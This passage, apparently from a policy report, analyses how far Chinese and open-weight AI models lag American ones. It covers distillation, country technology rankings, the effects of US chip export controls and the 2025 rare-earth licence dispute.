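The cybersecurity estimates in the table come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Mozilla's estimate, which Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, is based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

| Estimate | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
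| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | Chinese and American models, general ability | About 6.5 |
| Edwards and Emberson, January–May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, task length | 4.4 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | About 3 |
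| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 |

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the two kinds of comparison overlap a lot. The choice of tests probably matters more. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and can tune a model for a test that everyone reports.

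Longer tasks also seem to widen the gap. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, matched an American model from February on short cybersecurity tasks, but on long simulated attacks it matched only an American model from November 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also matched GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to the February model, and judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

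A model that lags by six months can still be dangerous. Epoch AI found that Z.ai's next version, GLM-5.3, could turn Firefox security fixes that users hadn't yet received into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

All these estimates are based on public release dates. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead. A lead of seven months seems a reasonable estimate for released models, and nine months when unreleased models are included.

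A much smaller gap appears in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the top American model leads by 2.7%, as MeriTalk reports. According to Fortune, the index compares models by their Arena scores, which come from people who vote between two anonymous answers. A percentage means little here because the scale has no natural zero. If the best score is around 1,500, then 2.7% is about 40 points, and the usual formula turns that into a win rate:

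1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 0.56

People would therefore prefer the American answer about 56 times in 100. Many of the questions people ask are easy enough for both models to answer well, so the models can nearly tie in the Arena even if one is seven months behind on hard problems.

### European and Indian models

Mistral's Medium 3 scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released roughly six and a half months earlier. It was well behind China's DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 139.3 in January. But Epoch AI's range for Medium 3 runs from 125 to 136, and a score of 125 would only have equalled the first GPT-4, which was more than two years old. Mistral has released newer models since, so these figures describe its position in 2025.

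Epoch AI lists Google's Gemini models as both American and British because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though an American company owns the models. The British listing doesn't count toward the EU's total, since Britain has left the EU.

India is harder to place, and any estimate of its lag in months would be a guess. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) includes two models from the Indian developer Sarvam, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The larger has about a twentieth of the 2 trillion parameters at which Beijing has proposed requiring export licences. A model of that size can be cheap and useful without competing at the frontier. The usual tests are mostly in English, so they would miss much of the value of a model built for Indian languages.

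Europe and India can download Chinese models instead, but the best ones are expensive to run. Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 AI chips. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scores about 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores about 23 points below. A hospital that keeps an open-weight model as a fallback will probably have one of these weaker models and be well over four months behind the leading models.

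### How much distillation explains

Chinese developers are less far behind than their limited compute would suggest. The Institute for Progress estimates that the leading American laboratories' 16-fold advantage in compute should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation.

Past models suggest that each doubling of compute is worth a roughly constant amount of time. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each is worth about 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months therefore equals two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

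The estimate depends heavily on the 16-fold figure. If Chinese laboratories have twice as much compute as the institute thinks, which is possible given how much the chip counts vary, the expected lead falls to 9.75 months, leaving only about three months to explain. Better algorithms could explain some of that gap, although ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories find more of them than American ones do. ChinaTalk also thinks Chinese developers save money by waiting for training data and techniques that American companies have already paid for. It calls this wider advantage "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind the leader.

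In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) traces distillation to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues. In distillation, a developer can copy a stronger model's answers or step-by-step reasoning. It can also have the stronger model clean training data or grade attempts at a problem by the developer's own model, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

Training on a stronger model's output can raise a model's scores substantially. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own best model. But a large model already near the frontier has less to gain than a small model learning from a much stronger one.

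OpenAI has accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect its models' outputs and of using disguised third-party routers to get around its restrictions, according to Just Security. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through fraudulent accounts, which LawAI numbers at about 24,000. A White House memo in April described the campaigns as deliberate. By September Anthropic was accusing five Chinese companies of collecting more than 180 million messages in five months, including 151 million by Alibaba.

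CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It says that even a third of this would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples used for DeepSeek-R1. A third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or eight to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges, so the other two companies each received far less than a third. Lambert considers the campaigns' effect very mixed in his Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*.

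Beijing calls the accusations unfounded, and several leading Chinese laboratories reject the idea that distillation explains their progress. A laboratory that distilled Claude could still truthfully say this. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai argues that Washington wants to keep AI access and competition in line with American interests.

Some of the evidence for distillation comes from China, however. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, which suggests that someone there was doing it or tempted to. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Zhang wanted to avoid trouble with the White House and thought that copying Claude could close the gap but was unlikely to put ByteDance ahead.

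Some Chinese companies very likely distilled American models on a large scale, but how much they gained is much less certain. CNAS itself points out that Chinese models are strongest in coding and science, which would happen if their developers had copied those skills, but also if they had concentrated on the most profitable ones. Measuring the gain properly would require training the same large model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

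A rougher test has already started. In October Anthropic said that new defences had cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways round them. If the Institute for Progress is right and the defences last, the Chinese lag should grow towards 13 months. But Washington restricted chip rentals a month later, which should also widen the gap, so researchers will find it hard to separate the two effects.

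### Talent and money

More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the main AI conference, but many of them work in the United States. According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025, and Chinese-origin researchers make up 35.7% of top AI researchers in the United States. Counting researchers by origin therefore attributes to China people who are building American models. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries.

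The United States leads by a wide margin in private AI investment, which reached $285.9 billion there in 2025, according to Stanford's index. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Counts of private investment favour the United States because they leave out most of what Chinese state funds spend and don't adjust for lower Chinese salaries. The American total can also overstate the resources behind it when chip companies invest in developers who spend the money on those companies' chips.

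Counts of papers and patents have the opposite bias. China has a huge number of university researchers, and its institutions have long rewarded them for publishing. American companies do much of the frontier research and increasingly keep it secret, so some of the most valuable results never become papers. Citations measure quality better than paper counts do, but they also inflate a large country's score if researchers cite their compatriots more often than they cite foreigners.

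### What the country rankings count

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is a website that ranks countries using statistics from the university's AI Index. It scales indicators for research, talent, investment, policy and other areas, then averages them with weights that users can change. With Stanford's own weights, the 2025 edition gave the United States 78.6 points out of 100, China 37.0 and India 21.6. India's third place partly reflects its large number of people with AI skills, including those who work for foreign companies. The EU doesn't appear, because its members have separate entries.

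The Critical and Emerging Technologies Index from Harvard's Belfer Center covers five fields. Semiconductors count for 35% of the total score, AI for 25%, biotechnology for 20%, space for 15% and quantum technology for 5%. In 2025 the United States scored 84.3 and China 65.6. Europe, counted as a single entry, came third with 41.0, well ahead of India. The United States led China in all five fields.

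The Critical Technology Tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) gives almost the reverse result. For each technology, it measures countries' shares of the most-cited 10% of recent papers. China led in 66 of 74 technologies in the December 2025 edition, and the United States led in the other eight. India ranked in the top five for 45 of the 64 technologies in the 2024 edition. These shares reflect current research influence, which may predict industrial strength in ten years but is a poor guide to which countries can make advanced chips today.

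JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* points out that analysts don't agree on which factors matter most. Even in an index of only two indicators, private AI investment and new industrial robots, the ranking can depend on how much weight each one gets. In 2024 the United States had $109.1 billion of investment and China $9.3 billion, according to Stanford. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 34,200 new robots in American factories and 295,000 in Chinese ones. If the leader in each indicator gets 100 points and the other country gets a proportional score, the United States scores 11.6 for robots and China 8.5 for investment.

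| Weight on investment | Weight on robots | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 64.6 | 45.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 55.8 | 54.3 |
| 40% | 60% | 47.0 | 63.4 |

The ranking changes when the weight on investment falls below about 49%. The correct weight depends on what the index is for, so the data can't determine whether it is 45% or 55%.

Whether a ranking counts the EU as one bloc or as separate countries matters just as much. Germany installed about 27,000 robots in 2024 and came fifth, behind China, Japan, the United States and South Korea. The EU as a whole installed 67,800, which would put it second, with about twice the American total. Adding up the members makes sense for robots, investment or papers, since a company can use a robot in Slovakia to supply a customer in Spain. But when the measure is the best AI model, the EU's position depends on Mistral however its members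 are counted, because several weak models don't add up to a strong one.

### Quantum technology, biotechnology and robotics

China is closer to the United States in quantum technology and biotechnology than in chips, according to the Belfer Center. ASPI puts the United States ahead in research on quantum computing, where American companies such as IBM and Google have also invested, and China ahead in quantum communication and sensing. The Belfer Center gives quantum technology only 5% of the weight in its index, partly because most uses are years away. A government worried about quantum computers breaking its encryption would reasonably give it more weight.

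The Belfer Center found that the American lead was smallest in biotechnology, and thought China could overtake the United States there sooner than in any other field. China is particularly strong in making drugs. In ASPI's 2024 edition, the United States led in research on vaccines and genetic engineering, and China led in synthetic biology. Europe is relatively strong in biotechnology and quantum technology, so an index that gave chips less weight would give it a higher score.

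China's lead is clearest in robotics. In 2024, China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots, over eight times as many as the United States and about 32 times as many as India, which installed 9,100. Installations measure how many robots a country puts to use rather than its ability to make them. China bought most of its robots from foreign companies until 2024, when Chinese manufacturers supplied more than half of their home market for the first time.

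## What the chip controls have done to China's AI

The American chip controls have probably left Chinese AI developers with less computing power than they would otherwise have had, and have brought Chinese chipmakers customers who used to buy from Nvidia. The effect on Chinese models is harder to establish. They have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Critics of the controls can point out that the gap hasn't steadily grown, and supporters can answer that the gap would otherwise have closed.

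### Finding a comparison group

Economists usually estimate what would have happened without a policy by finding a similar group that the policy missed. They call the method difference-in-differences:

effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

Suppose companies that lose access to American parts raise their research spending from 100 to 150, while similar companies that keep access raise theirs from 100 to 120. The estimated effect is 50 − 20 = 30. This assumes that spending in both groups would have grown by the same amount without the policy. An event study helps to check this assumption by repeating the comparison for each week or year before and after the policy. If the groups were diverging before the policy, the estimate is suspect.

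No other country resembles China in everything except its freedom to buy Nvidia's best chips, so economists have nothing to compare China's AI industry as a whole with. They compare companies, products or software projects instead, but those results don't simply add up to the national effect. For example, if a restricted company loses its customers to an unrestricted Chinese rival, comparing the two shows a large loss even though China as a whole has lost nothing.

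### What earlier controls did to companies

The cleanest comparison comes from 2007, when the United States restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS had drafted a list of 77 product categories, then dropped 18. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported any of the remaining 59 with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

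The affected companies' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by almost 90% relative to the comparison group. Their total imports of those goods fell by 55%, so other countries replaced only part of the loss. The companies raised their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies.

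This is good evidence that controls can provoke research. However, BIS chose the 18 categories mainly for their military usefulness, and Beijing may have been about to fund research on the most militarily useful goods anyway. Patents also measure effort better than success, since a company can raise its research budget by half and still be unable to build an EUV machine.

Companies on the Entity List have done much worse in revenue and employment. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compared 149 Chinese companies on the list with similar companies that were not on it. The three economists work at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. Being put on the list reduced revenue by an average of 58% and employment by 33%, and the losses grew over five years. It had no significant effect on profits or on the companies'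 ability to pay their debts.

The study covers the 149 companies with enough data, out of more than 1,200 on the list. All kept reporting for at least three years after BIS listed them, so the sample leaves out companies that quickly failed. The data also don't show whether a company moved its business to a new, unlisted subsidiary, which would make the loss look larger than it was. The average company had revenue of about 700 million yuan (roughly $100 million) before its listing. Huawei's revenue is more than a thousand times that, so the study is of little use for judging the effect on Huawei, the company that matters most to China's AI chip supply.

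American suppliers lost business too. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, compared suppliers affected by BIS restrictions on their Chinese customers with other US exporters to China of similar size in the same industries. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. They also dropped Chinese customers that BIS hadn't restricted, probably because they feared those customers would resell the goods, and they didn't find replacements elsewhere within three years. Their share prices fell by about 2.5% more than market movements would predict, a loss of $130 billion across 156 companies that reflects investors' expectations rather than sales already lost.

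The restricted Chinese companies found new suppliers in China and bought more from foreign companies that the controls didn't cover. ASML, for example, sold them more lithography machines until the Dutch government intervened, according to Crosignani and colleagues. Revenue could still have fallen, as Albertson and colleagues found, if the replacement parts were worse or more expensive.

Research is divided on whether listing makes companies more innovative. Albertson and colleagues cite four recent papers in which listed companies did more research or filed more patents, but other work has found that listing reduces both the number and quality of a company's patents.

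Controls could also slow China by reducing the flow of ideas. The closest evidence concerns the trade conflict that began in 2017, which involved tariffs and investment limits as well as export restrictions. *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracked patent applications between China and other countries from 2015 to 2020 in about 39,000 narrow fields of technology. It found no significant effect overall, but in the fields that were affected, American applications in China fell by 12–40%.

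Those fields tended to be close to basic science, with a small gap between the two countries, and AI fits that description fairly well. But the data end before the 2022 chip controls, so this is only an analogy. The statistical method also groups fields by how they responded, so a large effect in the worst-affected group is unsurprising.

### Open models after American announcements

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the subject. It uses records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to test whether American restrictions push Chinese developers towards open AI. It measures this by counting "forks", copies of a project that developers make to use or change it, in the five weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which mainly subsidised American factories,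 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

Weekly forks per AI project rose by 0.143 in the series for China and by 0.012 in that for the United States, a difference of 0.131, or about one extra fork per project every eight weeks. Jin and colleagues also subtracted the change for projects unrelated to AI, in case Chinese programmers had become busier overall.

The study's main weakness is how it assigned forks to countries. It counted every fork made before 6 p.m. as Chinese and every later one as American, which gives China 18 hours of the day and the United States six. If the clock was Universal Time, which GitHub uses in its public records, the Chinese series also includes the working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York. The extra hours alone don't explain the result, because they would make the Chinese increase about three times as large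 as the American one, and it was 12 times as large. But some of the Chinese increase may have come from Europe or India.

The timing also makes the results harder to interpret. The baseline for the controls of October 7, 2022, is the week before, which included most of China's National Day holiday, when programmers there presumably fork less. DeepSeek released its V3 model 24 days after the controls of December 2024, and developers may have been reacting to that release. Comparing with other software helps correct for the holiday but not for the release.

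Jin and colleagues also found that after the 2022 controls China gained on the United States in the number of papers about using less compute, for example by compressing models or running them on phones. But they compared numbers of papers rather than shares of each country's research, and China's total output of AI papers was growing quickly. These results fit the idea that scarcity encouraged open and efficient AI, but they don't show how much of the trend the controls caused, and Beijing had already supported open source since at least 2017.

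There is better evidence that outside developers improve open models after release. Jin and colleagues compared 189 open models with 1,792 versions that users had adapted from them. The best of these versions often matched or beat the best originals of similar size. The advantage was greatest for small models and shrank for large ones, so adaptation helps least at the frontier.

### What Chinese factories can make

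The effect on production is easier to trace, because Washington and its allies blocked particular machines and parts, and the shortages in Chinese factories match what was blocked. SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI processors, has no EUV machines and is largely limited to the 7-nanometre generation. (The number is a label, not a measurement, and smaller means more advanced.) Nvidia last used that generation for the A100, released in 2020.

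*Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026 and was running pilot production of 5-nanometre chips on older equipment. Pilot production doesn't show that SMIC can make these chips cheaply or in quantity. In December, the Hindustan Times article *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reported that SMIC's capacity was still limited and growing slowly, largely because the company had trouble getting the best tools.

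Memory has been at least as serious a problem. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that Huawei could get up to 1.5 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, in 2025. Each Huawei Ascend 910C chip uses two, so that would have been enough for 750,000 chips. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 because it couldn't get enough high-bandwidth memory. Washington had restricted exports of that memory in December 2024.

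China's CXMT has since started making HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022. Only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. At that yield, a factory has to make four times as much memory as one with an 80% yield to deliver the same amount.

McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made nearly 3 million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. Huawei's production in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese factories could do by themselves.

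In December 2025, McGuire, who wants to keep the controls, compared Huawei's published plans with Nvidia's. The high case in the table assumes twice as many Huawei chips as the central case, which was already at the upper end of public estimates.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, central case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
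| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's output of compute as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Huawei's share falls even though its output grows fivefold, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. In the high case for 2027, Huawei makes 40% as many chips as Nvidia but only 2% as much computing power, so the average Nvidia chip would be about 20 times as powerful as the average Huawei chip. In the central case, Huawei's share falls from under 3% to 1%.

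The output forecast has held up fairly well. Huawei's target of 750,000 of its newest chips for 2026 is close to the central case, which also includes older models. McGuire predicted Beijing's behaviour less accurately. McGuire thought China's refusal of Nvidia's H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips, but Beijing then kept out most of the better H200s too.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* is more positive about Huawei's designs, finding that Chinese chips had been catching up on several measures of speed and data transfer. But it found that manufacturing at scale was a bottleneck, because the controls on tools make each chip more expensive. It also reported that China's top developers still relied mainly on Nvidia.

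Market shares look more encouraging for China, but they don't measure whether it has enough chips. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to a Chinese broker cited by Hindustan Times. The bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of the market in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But if China made 40 chips and imported 60, cutting imports to four would raise the domestic share above 90% with no increase in Chinese production.

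Chinese developers have felt the chip shortage most when running their models. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it publicly acknowledged complaints that the model was extremely slow, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem. American developers were also short of chips, so the controls don't account for all of the slowness, but American companies could buy whatever Nvidia could make.

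### What the November 2026 rule could add

Chinese developers made up for part of the shortage by renting chips abroad, which the rule of November 2026 restricts. ChinaTalk modelled the effect as months of "compute delay". If China reaches in June the compute it would otherwise have reached in March, the delay is three months. The model includes only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, because training a frontier model takes a large cluster.

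For every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops, ChinaTalk estimates a delay of slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The result therefore depends on how much the rule stops, and this accounts for about half of the model's uncertainty. As a rough approximation:

share stopped = share the rule covers × share BIS refuses to license × share that doesn't leak

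If the rule covers 95% of rented compute, BIS refuses 90% of that, and 20% of the refused compute leaks through intermediaries, the rule stops 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 68%, of rented compute, which means a delay of at least seven months. If companies instead use the exemption for recommender systems to bring coverage down to 60%, BIS refuses half, and 40% leaks, the rule stops only 18%, and the delay is about two months. These inputs are invented but plausible.

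Leakage is a real possibility. US authorities are criminally investigating Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company at the centre of the smuggling estimates, which reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Moonshot has looked for compute in Europe, and an analyst quoted by Hindustan Times thinks middlemen could lease it in Japan or Kazakhstan. But three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants, so inspectors know to start there.

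Suppliers have already pulled back. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reported that bankers were reconsidering loans to a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance. Some of this would have happened without the rule. Oracle cancelled a planned lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after US officials expressed concern but before BIS acted.

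A delay in compute causes a shorter delay in models. The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of compute advances models by about 3.25 months. If Chinese compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, a seven-month delay means about three-quarters of a doubling is lost, which sets models back two and a half months. A two-month delay sets them back less than one month. The rule could therefore widen an average gap of seven months to between eight and ten, assuming that distillation continues as before.

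Distillation may not continue as before, so the first reported delays are hard to attribute. Zhipu (Z.ai) had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November 2026. A Reuters source said that American defences against distillation had already delayed it, and that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect only on November 19, so it can hardly explain why a model due that month was behind schedule.

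Moonshot's delay would have more to do with chips, because it rents most of its training compute abroad. It released major models six months apart, in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that losing all overseas access could stretch that gap to 12 months or more, with Kimi K4 arriving around the middle of 2027. That would be a delay of about six months for one company, far more than the average effect calculated above. Moonshot says its progress comes from its own designs, but a second person told Reuters that anti-distillation measures had also slowed it and that it had started to distil Google's and Meta's models instead.

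Kyle Chan told Lin that blocking distillation and restricting rented compute affect different stages of development. Copied answers are most useful in post-training, which refines an already trained model for particular tasks. Rented compute matters most for pretraining, the long first stage that gives a flagship its basic abilities. If Chan is right, blocking distillation should soon slow the smaller updates between flagships, and restricting rented compute should later slow the flagships themselves.

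The effects will also differ among companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, and they earn money from other businesses. Even so, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax aren't profitable and depend on new models to attract investors, so a year without one could threaten their survival. The founder of an education company said in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that companies that only build applications have noticed little effect, because few of them train their own models.

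### Whether the controls backfire

Jordamøn argues that Beijing learned from Washington's repeated reversals not to rely on American chips, and that each restriction sped up the development of replacements. This is partly right. The Chinese government had aimed to lead the semiconductor industry since 2014 and didn't need persuading, but China's private internet companies preferred Nvidia's chips and mostly still do. The controls gave those companies a reason to switch, much as the 2007 rule led importers to do more research. By 2026, however, Beijing was also blocking chips that Washington had approved, and American controls didn't cause that part of the shift.

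China's chip industry has grown, but the country may not have more compute than it would have had without the controls. By a rough calculation, the two amounts were close at the end of 2025. Nvidia made about 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, four-fifths of them Blackwells worth about 2.5 H100s each. It made about half as many chips in 2024, counted as one H100 each, which brings the two-year total to around 12 million H100-equivalents. Before the controls, China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire. At that share, it might have bought 2.4 to 3 million H100-equivalents.

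By the April 2026 count, Chinese developers had access to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents of foreign chips despite the controls, through legal imports, smuggling and renting. The shortfall in foreign chips was therefore between 500,000 and 1.1 million, while Chinese factories had supplied about 900,000. If the shortfall was 500,000, the controls increased China's total compute if they were responsible for more than about 55% of the Chinese-made chips. If it was 1.1 million, they reduced the total even if they were responsible for all of them. Some of the Chinese-made chips would have existed without the controls, given Beijing's earlier plans, so the controls probably reduced China's total, though perhaps not by much.

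This would also explain why the gap between models didn't grow much. Chinese developers got most of the foreign compute they might have bought in an open market, at a higher price and with more trouble. If the November rule removes most of the rented chips, the loss will be much larger, and Huawei can't make up for it quickly. Even in McGuire's high case, Huawei would make only 2% as much compute as Nvidia in 2027, about a tenth of the share that China used to buy.

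Several analysts think the controls will slow China now but strengthen its chip industry later. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, says in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) that the remote-access rule will slow innovation at China's AI companies but is "great news" for its chipmakers, who now have the whole Chinese market. The table shows what each view implies if BIS enforces the rule.

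| View | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| The controls mainly slow China | Flagship models arrive months late, and the gap grows to nine months or more | The gap keeps growing because Chinese chip output remains too small |
| The controls mainly speed up self-sufficiency | A leading model trained on Chinese chips appears with little delay | Chinese chips meet most demand, and the gap narrows |
| They slow China first and strengthen it later | Flagships are late, but more training moves to Chinese chips | The gap stops growing, and further American restrictions have less effect |

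Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* predicts a gap of about nine months, mostly because of the crackdown on distillation. For 2027, that prediction fits both the first and the third view. The clearest evidence for self-sufficiency would be a competitive model trained entirely on Chinese chips. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's Ascend processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told Lin that 2027 will be "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can run reliably through long training runs. One success would show that such training is possible, but not that Huawei can make enough chips for other developers.

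The first part of the combined view looks most likely for 2027, because new chip factories take years to build and the rented chips could be gone by spring. The second part is much less certain, because it requires SMIC to make more advanced chips in quantity and CXMT to fix its memory yields. Hindustan Times forecasts that the restrictions "won't work for ever" but doesn't say when either will happen. If CXMT's yield is still around a fifth at the end of 2027, the view that the controls mainly slow China will be the better guide to 2028.

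Beijing can also change the outcome for 2027 by itself, by admitting the roughly 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong. They would provide about half as much compute as ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent abroad, which would make it much easier for Chinese developers to replace the compute they lose. If Beijing keeps the chips out and Chinese models fall further behind, its own policy will have caused part of the delay.

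## Three cases in which a supply was cut off

The American chip controls have worked slowly, and economists still can't say exactly what they achieved. Three other cut-offs had obvious effects within weeks. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, and later that year it blocked exports of car chips made by Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner. In June 2026 the United States ended foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models.

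### China's rare-earth licences

China refines most of the world's rare earths and makes most of the magnets that use them. On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, the Chinese Commerce Ministry began to require export licences for seven of these elements: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* (2025) identifies the measure as Announcement No. 18. Small amounts of dysprosium and terbium stop magnets from weakening when hot, so makers of electric cars, wind turbines and missiles need both elements.

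The licences applied to buyers everywhere, including European and Indian companies with no part in the tariff dispute. Officials had 45 working days, or about two months, to decide each application. In May, China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs data. The price agency Argus reported that the price of dysprosium in Europe had tripled to about $850 a kilogram. If an electric car contains 100 grams of it, the increase adds less than $60 to the car's cost. Manufacturers could have paid that, but without a licence they often couldn't get the magnets at all.

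CLEPA, the association of European car-parts makers, said in June 2025 that Chinese officials had approved only about a quarter of its members' applications and that several European production lines had stopped. In India, Maruti Suzuki reportedly cut its plan for its first electric car from about 26,500 vehicles to 8,200 for the six months to September, though it hoped to catch up later. In the United States, Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May.

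Washington retaliated by restricting exports of chip design software to China, and lifted the restriction in July after Beijing agreed to speed up licences. Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again was also part of the magnet negotiations. By August magnet exports had recovered.

In October 2025 Beijing announced much broader controls. They added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the list, along with some processing and battery technologies. According to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, they would also have covered foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. A $500 motor containing 50 cents' worth of these materials would have needed a Chinese licence. Foreign-made goods would also have been covered if the manufacturer used Chinese rare-earth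 technology, according to the mining publication Skillings.

Shaping Tomorrow's *Suspended, Not Dismantled* (2026) calls this far stricter than US law, which usually covers a foreign product only if American content makes up more than 25% of its value. That comparison is a little unfair to Beijing, because the foreign direct product rule, which Washington uses for AI chips, has no minimum share of American content.

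Even before the main provisions of the October controls took effect, exporters weren't sure which magnets would need licences, and some companies with valid permits held back shipments, according to the consultancy Project Blue. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. At the end of October, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and China agreed to suspend the new controls for a year. In return, Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, according to FDD's *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025). It also dropped the 100% tariff and paused some others, Fortune (2025) reported.

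On November 9, 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, Beijing extended it to January 10, 2027, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Beijing has separately suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until January 27. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out that China's general licensing requirements and its ban on exports to the US military remain.

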